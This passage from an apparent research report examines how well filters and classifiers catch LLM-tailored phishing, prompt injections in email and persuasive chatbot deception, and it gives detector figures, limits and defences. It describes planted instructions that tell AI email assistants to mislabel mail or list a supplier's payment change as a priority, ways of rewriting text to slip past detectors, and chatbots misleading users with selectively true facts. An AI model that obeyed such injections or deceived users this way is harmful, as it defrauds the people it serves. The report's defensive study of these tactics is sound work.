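Czybik and colleagues report that using a model to tailor phishing emails to their recipients multiplied the click rate by 2.74. For generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote them made no difference to the click rate. The gain therefore came from the personal details, and fluent prose alone added nothing.

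Tailoring with a language model cost about 3 cents an email. The paper also reports a total of $150 for the 3,310 people with public information, or 4.5 cents each, so the lower figure may leave out some costs. At 3 cents an email and a 10% click rate, each click costs 30 cents. Emails tailored by people were clicked more often, but if tailoring one by hand takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, each click costs about $21. At 3 cents each, the 100 rewrites in the calculation above would cost $3.

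The method did not work for everyone, because fewer than half of the participants had public information that the program could link to their address. Click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of this information, so having more did not always help the attacker. The experiment measured clicks, and a person who clicks may still decline to enter a password. It also does not show how many of these emails a filter would stop.

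Other studies support the same conclusion, with weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* tested automated emails on 101 recruited participants, and Liu and colleagues give the click rate as 54%. The much lower click rate at the university probably better indicates what a large campaign would achieve, because it covers thousands of people who had not volunteered for a small study.

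*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge simulated phishing emails with four levels of workplace detail. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would express an intention to click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, and the study measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

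An attacker needs little material to personalise an email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), models wrote emails using the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and 10 to 15 posts were enough to extract the useful context. The researchers never sent the emails. Each email mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and similar details, but only one or two came from the target's own posts, and the model had invented most of the rest. Invented details may impress a reader, but they also give a filter more claims to check.

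### How filters fare on model-written mail

Many phishing emails now seem to involve a model. Liu and colleagues cite an industry report's figure of 82.6% for 2025, which they describe in one place as the share of phishing emails that are "AI-generated" and in another as the share that contain some AI-generated content. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite what appears to be the same finding as the share showing "signs of AI use". This last description is the most cautious, and it would include an email that a person wrote and a model corrected. Chen and colleagues also report that US victims attributed just over $10.3 million of losses in 2025 to phishing involving language models. That is far less than the billions lost to business email compromise, but victims can seldom tell whether a model wrote an email.

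Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and model-written text. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on the model-written text. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The collections also differ in other ways, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

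A second test avoids that problem. The researchers used the same 1,600 phishing messages in three versions, which differed only in how a program had rewritten them. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, and 0.46 when a model was free to rephrase. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, improved from 0.23 to 0.42. An attacker who tunes an email to get past one filter therefore cannot assume that it will get past another, which may even catch the tuned version more easily.

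The choice of detector also matters. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing that a DeepSeek model wrote, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's overall score on that set was only 0.20, so it probably flagged a lot of legitimate text too.

The phishing messages that got past detectors tended to contain fewer blunt requests. Phishing V3, the best industrial detector, more often missed messages that lacked urgency, a mention of a login or a request for information. Conversational wording made no clear difference.

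Chen and colleagues also scored the texts for persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on every combination of techniques they reported. In model-written text, that difference largely disappeared, and for twelve combinations it reversed. Models made the phishing more persuasive, but they usually made the legitimate messages more persuasive still. If honest senders also use models, a persuasive tone becomes weaker evidence of phishing.

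These detectors mainly judged text, without the sender history and link records that a real filter uses, so the results don't measure the performance of a complete email gateway. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites an older experiment with the same limitation, in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on text from ChatGPT.

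By contrast, Microsoft (2025) reports detecting and blocking a password-stealing campaign that had probably used AI-generated code to disguise its payload. Proofpoint argues that filters relying on behaviour alone are becoming less effective, and proposes looking for the email's intent instead (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Proofpoint sells that alternative, and its criticism applies less to most of the filters described so far, which combine several kinds of evidence.

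### PiMRef: checking who the sender claims to be

A rewrite can change every word of a phishing email, but to be convincing, the sender usually still has to pose as someone the recipient trusts. PiMRef, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, checks the sender's claimed identity.

PiMRef first finds the words that state the sender's identity, such as the conference name "ACM CCS 2026". It then looks up that identity in a list of 3,650 organisations and the domains they use to send mail. If the stated sender is a colleague, PiMRef compares the sending domain with the recipient's. A separate step looks for a request to act, such as clicking a link or replying. PiMRef raises an alert only if the domain does not belong to the stated sender and the email contains such a request. If it recognised Jane's request for a wire transfer as a colleague's, it would raise an alert, because acrne.com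 is not acme.com.

Both conditions matter. Without the second, the false-positive rate on one collection of legitimate mail rose from 1.2% to 13.8%. Without the check on supposed colleagues, recall on a collection of real phishing fell from 91% to 65%.

The researchers tested PiMRef on 12,289 emails from three sources:

| Source | Emails | Phishing | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Three volunteers' mailboxes | 9,369 | 93, of which 87 planted | Precision 90.3% |
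| A university's spam feed | 2,850 | 1,868 | Recall 80.5% |
| A decoy address given to phishing sites | 70 | 70 | Recall 87.1% |

The precision figure, based on 93 correct alerts and 10 false ones, is inflated by the researchers' own test emails. They had written 87 of the 93 phishing emails with a language model and sent them to the volunteers. With only the six real attacks, there would have been 16 alerts and a precision of 37.5%. About one in 930 legitimate emails triggered a false alarm, a far higher rate than BEC-Guard's.

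The recall figures come from real phishing, but the spam feed contained only emails that the university's filter had already caught. It therefore does not show how PiMRef handles emails that the filter missed. The planted emails give some idea, because PiMRef caught all 87 of them and the university's filter caught three.

The most striking results come only from synthetic mail. Liu and colleagues used public profiles of 681 researchers to generate 14,672 spear-phishing emails, each posing as an organisation likely to interest its target. PiMRef caught 86.4% of them, while the common filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd each caught under 0.3%. The comparison is rather unfair to those two filters because the emails had never been sent and their links led nowhere, so there was no delivery route or link reputation to examine. When the researchers had a model rearrange 500 of the emails, PiMRef still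 caught 81%, which supports the claim that it does not depend on wording.

Chen and colleagues included PiMRef in their comparison, where it scored about 0.08 on both human-written and model-written phishing, little better than chance. This is likely because many public collections contain the text of a message without a usable sender address, which PiMRef needs. The two papers' results are compatible if its accuracy depends on the sender address.

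False alarms occur mostly when an organisation sends mail from another organisation's domain. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, sent a newsletter from dowjones.com, its parent company's domain. PiMRef flagged 250 of 90,155 legitimate emails, or 0.28%. At that rate, the Berkeley laboratory, with its 250,000 emails a day, would have about 700 false alarms daily. Ten senders sent 216 of the 250 flagged emails, and exempting them would reduce the daily figure to fewer than 100. That is still too many legitimate emails to hold without review, but it might be tolerable if the filter only attached a warning.

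A specific warning may also work better than a standard banner. PiMRef can show users that a sender claims to represent a certain conference but uses an address the conference does not own. In a trial with 20 volunteers, those who saw its explanations identified phishing significantly more accurately and took about 13.5 seconds less per email.

An attacker can evade PiMRef by leaving the sender's identity vague. An email that says only "Hi, are you available?" contains no identity claim to check, and Liu and colleagues exclude such emails from their test. The researchers expect vagueness to make an email less convincing, but the opening messages of business email compromise are often this short, and the displayed name may be enough to convince the recipient. An email from a stolen account also passes, because the claimed identity matches the domain.

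### Filters and assistants that read with a language model

When a language model screens email, its verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to decide whether to follow the links in an email. Each model judged 2,000 emails under each of ten sets of standing instructions. The emails were synthetic, but the phishing links were real.

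GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they put efficiency first. On average, the 11 models tested let through 7% of the phishing emails under the security-first instructions, but they also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails. The models date from before March 2026, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes in instructions, but there would still be a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

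Litvak then looked for better instructions. The most successful ones had the model check whether the links in an email led to the sender's own domain. With these, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 emails of this kind. The models' explanations for letting these emails through nearly always fitted the instruction. They had compared the domains correctly, but the attacker controlled both the address and the link.

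The false-positive rate was also no longer low when legitimate emails linked to other domains. In 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails, the sender and the links shared a domain, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls on other sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of that sort, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72. He concludes that the model probably needs evidence from outside the email, such as the domain's age or a test of the link.

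A language model that reads email is also exposed to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the email. The attacker may instruct a filter to label the email harmless, or an assistant to give its user a false summary. A classifier that counts words can misclassify such an email, but it cannot follow the instructions in it.

In its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), Barracuda reported finding prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes more recent examples from the same company. One email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant. Another had hidden text instructing a summarising assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a "priority action". The recipient might ignore that request in an email from a stranger, but is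 more likely to act on it if it appears in a summary from their own assistant.

It is uncertain how common such emails are. Microsoft's count of almost 10,000 in four weeks is the best figure for email, but it includes only those that Microsoft caught. Khodayari and Acharya (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. A few templates accounted for most of them, which should make them easier to recognise, at least until people begin to vary the templates.

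The research on whether such instructions work is less complete. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested them against model-based phishing detectors, using web pages instead of emails. Success varied with the kind of instruction and its position on the page. Some instructions appeared in images, and the faint ones worked better against more capable models because those models were better at reading them.

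When an assistant searches a mailbox, the attacker must also get it to find the email that contains the instructions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) examines this step with ordinary requests, such as asking for a summary of how a deal reaches completion, when many legitimate emails are also relevant. Earlier tests often avoided this problem by having the user ask for the latest email. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) assumes an especially exposed filter, in which the model judges the email's text with no outside check on the sender.

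One defence is to remove whatever a human reader would not see. PiMRef turns each email into an image and reads the text from that image. In the researchers' tests, no invisible characters or white-on-white text reached the model. The same step deals with text salting, but it does not remove visible instructions. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted by Arntz, calls the removal of hidden content an arms race because each new way of encoding text opens another gap.

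A second defence is to limit what a misled model can do. *Clouding the Mirror* treats injection as a problem of the whole system, where the result depends partly on how the surrounding software restricts the model's output. If the model can only return a score for the wording, and separate programs check the domain and the links, an injected instruction can distort the score but not the other checks. It can do much more damage if the model is an assistant that can send mail or change records.

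The filter can also treat an injected instruction as evidence of an attack, as Microsoft's does, but a security newsletter that quotes such an instruction to explain it might look much the same as an attack.

Raines recommends human approval for payments. If the assistant puts a change of bank details on Joe's list, Joe can call the supplier on a number he already has. This check works whether a person or a model wrote the email, and even if the filter and the assistant have both failed.

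## Whether a classifier can recognise persuasive deception in text

Joe Barnes can check a change of bank details with the supplier, who knows whether it is true. Nearly all phishing depends on a factual claim that someone can check, usually about who is writing or where a link leads. Persuasive deception may instead consist entirely of true sentences, or depend on a claim that nobody can check yet.

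Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Alder fund, an invented investment fund that gained 12% last year, when most similar funds gained about 20%. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

- Honest: "The Alder fund gained 12% last year, less than most similar funds."
- Misleading: "The Alder fund gained 12% last year, more than any savings account."
- False: "The Alder fund gained 22% last year, more than most similar funds."

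A program with access to fund prices could catch the false answer by looking up one number. The same lookup would confirm the misleading answer, which is true but leaves out how similar funds did. If those funds had gained only 5%, the same answer would mislead hardly anyone. A classifier therefore needs the omitted figure as well as the text to tell whether the answer is deceptive. If the chatbot predicted that the fund would beat its rivals next year, nobody could check the claim before the user had to decide.

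Detection studies often merge three different targets. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including an honest one, such as a vaccine leaflet that uses no manipulation. A manipulative technique is a particular way of persuading, such as an appeal to fear or a false deadline. A falsehood is a claim that does not match the facts, even if the writer believed it or was not trying to persuade anyone, as when a chatbot gets a date wrong.

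### Detecting persuasion

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether persuasion is harder to detect when a language model writes it. The study began with human-written passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's opinions. Four language models then produced new versions of the persuasive passages in four ways: paraphrasing the passage, making its persuasion subtler, making its persuasion stronger, or writing a new text from a one-sentence summary.

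The Persuaficial benchmark has about 65,000 texts in six languages. Two annotators checked each of 400 English texts, and 88.2% passed every criterion. Most failures were due to small factual changes, and 97.7% of the texts passed the criteria for persuasion.

The same four models then acted as detectors, with no examples to learn from. Modzelewski and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

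F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if both are high. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The table gives the scores of two detectors on English texts, averaged over the four writing models:

| Detector and source | Human-written | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | From a summary |
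|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, news | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, news | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, ChangeMyView | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ChangeMyView | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Making the persuasion subtler lowered F1 by an average of 20% across four detectors and three English sources, with drops ranging from 5% to 46%. Making the persuasion stronger raised F1 by 5%, and writing from a summary raised it by 10%. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

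If the non-persuasive half of the news test stayed the same, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 of 0.40 means it caught only 25% to 31% of the subtler persuasive passages, compared with roughly 60% to 70% of the originals. Gemini's scores on ChangeMyView were steadier, but they are about what it would have scored by flagging every text as persuasive.

The subtler versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. Careful, honest writers do the same, so a detector cannot treat these habits on their own as warning signs. All four detectors were fairly small or old models, and current ones would probably do better. Even a perfect detector of persuasion, though, would flag a doctor's sound argument for a vaccine as well as a fraudster's pitch.

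### Detecting manipulative techniques

In principle, a classifier that looks for particular techniques should be able to tell a doctor's persuasion from a fraudster's. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques, in six groups that include simplification, distraction and attacks on reputation. Across nine languages, three of them absent from its training data, the classifier had a micro F1 of 41.8 and a macro F1 of 23.7 out of 100.

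Micro F1 pools all the classifier's decisions, so common techniques dominate it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual techniques, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. The gap between the two figures suggests the classifier does much worse on rare techniques. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 23.7 would mean about three in four flags were wrong and the classifier missed about three in four instances. The tool's classifier for framing, which identifies perspectives such as health or security, has a macro F1 of 59.9. The tool highlights suspicious sentences and lets the journalist adjust the threshold, which is a sensible way to use such an unreliable signal.

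Classifiers learn from human labels, and people often disagree about techniques. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each label 20% of messages as manipulative. They would agree on 68% of messages by chance alone (0.2² + 0.8²). If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

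In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators agreed well on the broad question of whether each of 200 articles was propaganda, with a κ of 0.81 to 0.85. Agreement between people and a detector on individual techniques varied more, with a κ of 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language, 0.40 to 0.49 for flag-waving, and 0.03 to 0.37 for casting doubt, which the researchers dropped. Readers can identify loaded language from the words themselves, but whether a writer is unfairly casting doubt on something depends partly on how doubtful it is.

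Manipulation seems even harder to recognise in conversations with chatbots. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns users of a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. They first tried to identify the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other at a κ of 0.35 to 0.49. A language-model classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance.

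Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and had the manipulative chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply, then based the warnings on that plan. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal. Accurate warnings can therefore help a great deal, but an outside screen would not normally have access to the chatbot's plan. Smith and colleagues call a reliable classifier an open problem.

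Rating a whole conversation may be easier than naming tactics. Two annotators in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) rated manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 35% of conversations. But their scores were often close, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that here counts close scores as partial agreement, was 0.61. A model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.57. The annotators compared only 17 conversations, so these figures are very uncertain.

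Jones and colleagues labelled persuaders' tactics in a sample of the study's conversations about reasoning questions. People agreed least on misleading statements, with a κ of 0.36 compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for every other category. The misleading answer about the Alder fund belongs to this category. Misleading statements were also among the few tactics associated with successful persuasion. The odds of success were about 50% higher when persuaders used them, although this does not prove that they caused the success.

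Labellers can agree much more when they have the missing facts. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) is a benchmark of information manipulation in conversations, including by omission. Two graduate students who relabelled 100 samples with all the contextual evidence reached a κ of 0.78. This is only loosely comparable with other studies because the task was different, and it does not show how well people would do without the evidence. But it is consistent with the fund example, where anyone who has the figures for similar funds can spot the misleading answer.

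Even accurate labels for techniques may be a poor guide to harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants towards a choice in public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of covert goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

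A model judge checked the replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, social pressure and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two sets of replies did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Across the study, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded.

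The eight cues do not include selective emphasis, so a judge using this list would probably pass all three answers about the fund. Other lists are longer but differ from one another. Smith and colleagues used 17 tactics, and *CogManip* (2026) has judges score each dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies. A screen's error rate therefore depends partly on which list its developers chose.

### Detecting lies from their style

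Some classifiers try to detect false accounts without checking any facts. Some draw on reality monitoring, the theory that people describing real events include more sensory and contextual detail, while invented accounts contain more signs of thinking. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 such models with an average accuracy of 74.4%. People relying on intuition do little better than chance.

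Pfründer and colleagues tested how easily a rewrite could fool a classifier of this kind. They trained it to tell true short personal stories from invented ones, and it judged 78% of unseen stories correctly. Human participants and Llama 3.3, a language model, then rewrote stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, trying to reverse its verdict. They had to keep the meaning and roughly the length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.

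The analysis covered 501 of these attacks. The table shows how often the attackers reversed the classifier's verdict:

| Aim | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People added signs of real experience and used fewer words about thinking to make a lie look true, and did the opposite to make a truth look like a lie. Llama changed more of the text, but whatever its aim, its versions had more signs of real experience, fewer words about thinking, and more complex sentences.

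Llama's style made lies look more truthful even without instructions to deceive. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies or the classifier, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies as true. When they told it to make the lies look true, the figure was 53.8% on the first attempt. Asking a model to tidy up a story would therefore make the text look more truthful whether the user was honest or lying.

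After the attacks, the classifier could still partly distinguish true stories from lies. Before them, it had an 86% chance of rating a randomly chosen true story as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. That chance fell to 77% after Llama's rewriting and to 59% after the human attacks. Llama's rewriting raised the truthfulness ratings of nearly all the stories, so a stricter threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy, but it would also wrongly flag more true stories that people had written without a model.

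The experiment used one classifier, one fairly old attacking model, and personal stories, which differ from arguments. The researchers also discarded the 70 human rewrites that raters found least faithful to the originals, but kept Llama's because they stayed close enough. Even so, a style-based classifier seems a poor choice for screening chatbots, whose text may look truthful by default. If the chatbot had stated the false return for the Alder fund, the number would have been wrong in any style.

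### Whether more persuasive chatbots make more false claims

Checking claims against outside facts avoids the problem of style, but it helps only to the extent that chatbots use false claims to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on this. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK either discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a set position, or served as a comparison group.

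One model extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% passed. To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. The messages all came from a single version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of accuracy evenly, which tends to raise a correlation. Still, the result is better than most of those for persuasion techniques.

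Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, and 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But with this instruction, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the version of the paper later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as systematic.

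In one exception to this pattern, the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, and accuracy rose by 4.9 points while persuasiveness hardly changed.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conditions with more claims per conversation were more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

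*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same explanation. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate information persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. However, the two numbers tend to rise together, so the difference is suggestive at best.

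More persuasive models tend to make more false claims, though the falsehoods may not be what makes them persuasive. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A fact-checker could flag the six or seven false claims in such a conversation, but it would pass the other 15 or so. Many of these accurate claims may simply have informed people, and a screen has no reason to stop those, but it is difficult to find the ones that mislead.

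### What fact-checking leaves

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a case in which the chatbot's conclusion was usually false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and gives belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

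| Model | Share of claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The two models with the fewest false claims were also the least persuasive, but GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it also failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In the rest, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect on belief. Among the three other models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and changed belief the most.

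A fact-checker would have removed only part of the harm, because GPT-4o could still select suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true statements side by side to imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and note that fact-checkers cannot flag a claim that is technically accurate. But they told the model in advance to be accurate, whereas deleting false claims from a finished answer might leave a less coherent, and so less persuasive, argument.

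Jones and colleagues' data suggest a more hopeful view. Persuaders made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. A fact-checker that caught every false claim would have flagged nearly all the conversations that contained a misleading statement. But these persuaders had no reason to avoid lying, and many had to defend the wrong answer to a question with only one right answer. A screen that blocked false claims would give an adaptive sender a reason to mislead with only true ones.

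Newer models may be better at misleading people. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for the earlier GPT-4.5. Both models made false statements in almost every conversation.

A screen could instead check the conclusion the whole answer supports. Costello and colleagues used their fact-checking system on the conspiracy theories themselves, and it rated 91% of them false. A screen that recognised an argument for a faked moon landing could flag it even if every sentence were true. This would not work for most of the political positions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because a position on taxes or immigration is not simply true or false. It would also work poorly for the Alder fund, because the user's likely conclusion, that the fund is a good choice, is partly a matter of judgement and the chatbot never stated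 it.

Some factual claims also have no settled answer when the text is screened. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used Hackenburg and colleagues' method and ran all its checks on 1 August 2026. It warns that results may differ between studies partly because online information has changed. A checker may find nothing about an event that happened an hour ago, or about a user's own employer or illness.

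### The base rate for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million messages a day and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would give these daily results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not deceptive | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |

Only 0.9% of the flags would be right. If reviewers spent four seconds on each flag, as the Berkeley analysts did, they would need about 1,100 hours a day, which is the work of 140 people on eight-hour shifts. But reviewers couldn't find out how similar funds performed in four seconds. At five minutes a flag, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

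For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 honest messages. BEC-Guard's content stage made errors far more often, but it checked only emails that the header stage had already flagged. A similar first stage would not work on a chatbot's answers, because they have no forged sender to detect.

A broader definition of deception would raise the classifier's precision. If selective truths count and one message in 100 is deceptive, the same classifier would make 900,000 correct flags and 990,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 48%. But the definition would then include the misleading statements on which labellers agree least. In the earlier example, two people with a κ of 0.38 disagreed on 20% of messages. Labels that inconsistent could not establish that a classifier's false-positive rate was 1%. Gmail and a campaign similarly could not agree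 on how many fundraising emails the filter had misjudged.

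## Where model outputs can be screened, and what the screen can do

Acme's gateway can hold an email because all outside mail passes through it before anyone reads it. Text from a language model reaches people by several routes, and some of these have no single point that all the text passes through. Suppose a broker builds an assistant on a commercial language model, instructs it to recommend the Alder fund, and lets it write to customers through a messaging app. When Joe Barnes asks about the fund, the assistant misleadingly replies that the fund gained 12% last year, more than any savings account. The company that runs the model, the messaging app, or software on Joe's phone could have screened that answer.

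### Three positions for a screen

The model company handles both the broker's instructions and the conversation, so its screen could find the instruction to recommend the fund. The messaging app has no access to that instruction, but it has the history of the broker's account, including how many strangers the account messages and how many of them block it. Software on Joe's phone could use his contacts and what he is doing in other apps, such as moving his savings.

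| | Model company | Channel | Recipient's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Instructions, whole conversation, the model's internal calculations | Sender's history and, unless encrypted, the messages | Whatever reaches the device, and the recipient's circumstances |
| Whom it serves | Its customer, who may be the sender | Senders and recipients, and often advertisers | The recipient |
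| What it can hold | Any part of an answer | A whole message | The display of a message, or an action such as opening a link |
| Who escapes it | Senders who run their own model | Senders who use another channel | Senders whose targets have no such software |

The model company has the best evidence, but the broker pays it. The company can forbid deceptive selling in its terms of use, but it may lose a customer if it enforces them.

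The broker can also avoid the model company by using an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The model's developer then never handles the answers, and the broker can leave out any screen the developer supplied with the model. A screen at the model company is therefore more useful against deception that no sender planned, such as a habit the model acquired in training.

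When Joe uses the model company's own app, the company is also the channel. Only software on his side is then independent of it.

### Checking an answer as it appears

Gmail can delay a suspicious email by a few minutes because the recipient is not waiting for it. A chatbot's user watches the answer appear and may have read the first sentence before the model writes the last. A screen can check the text as it streams and stop the answer partway, but that means classifying the answer before it is complete.

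Suppose an answer begins, "The Alder fund gained 12% last year, more than any savings account." The answer is honest if the next sentence is "Most similar funds gained about 20%," but misleading if it stops after the first sentence. No classifier could tell the two answers apart from the first sentence alone, because it is the same in both.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, faced a related problem when it built classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which checks each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

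The successor's first stage is a linear probe. For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks so far. The system averages the scores of recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

The training labels cover whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns dangerous, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position t in the answer a weight in training of

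exp(z_t) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_T)),

where z_t is the averaged score at that position and T is the last position. If an answer has only three positions, with scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Training depends almost entirely on the third position, where the dangerous text appears, and the probe can go on treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which matters because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

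This method works when some passage is harmful in itself, but the answer about the Alder fund misleads only by leaving out a sentence. A screen cannot establish that the sentence is missing until the answer ends. Even then, Joe might ask how similar funds did and get an honest reply that supplies the missing information. Persuasion may also build up over many turns, none of which would look suspicious alone.

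### What deployed classifiers cost

The first version of Anthropic's screen raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

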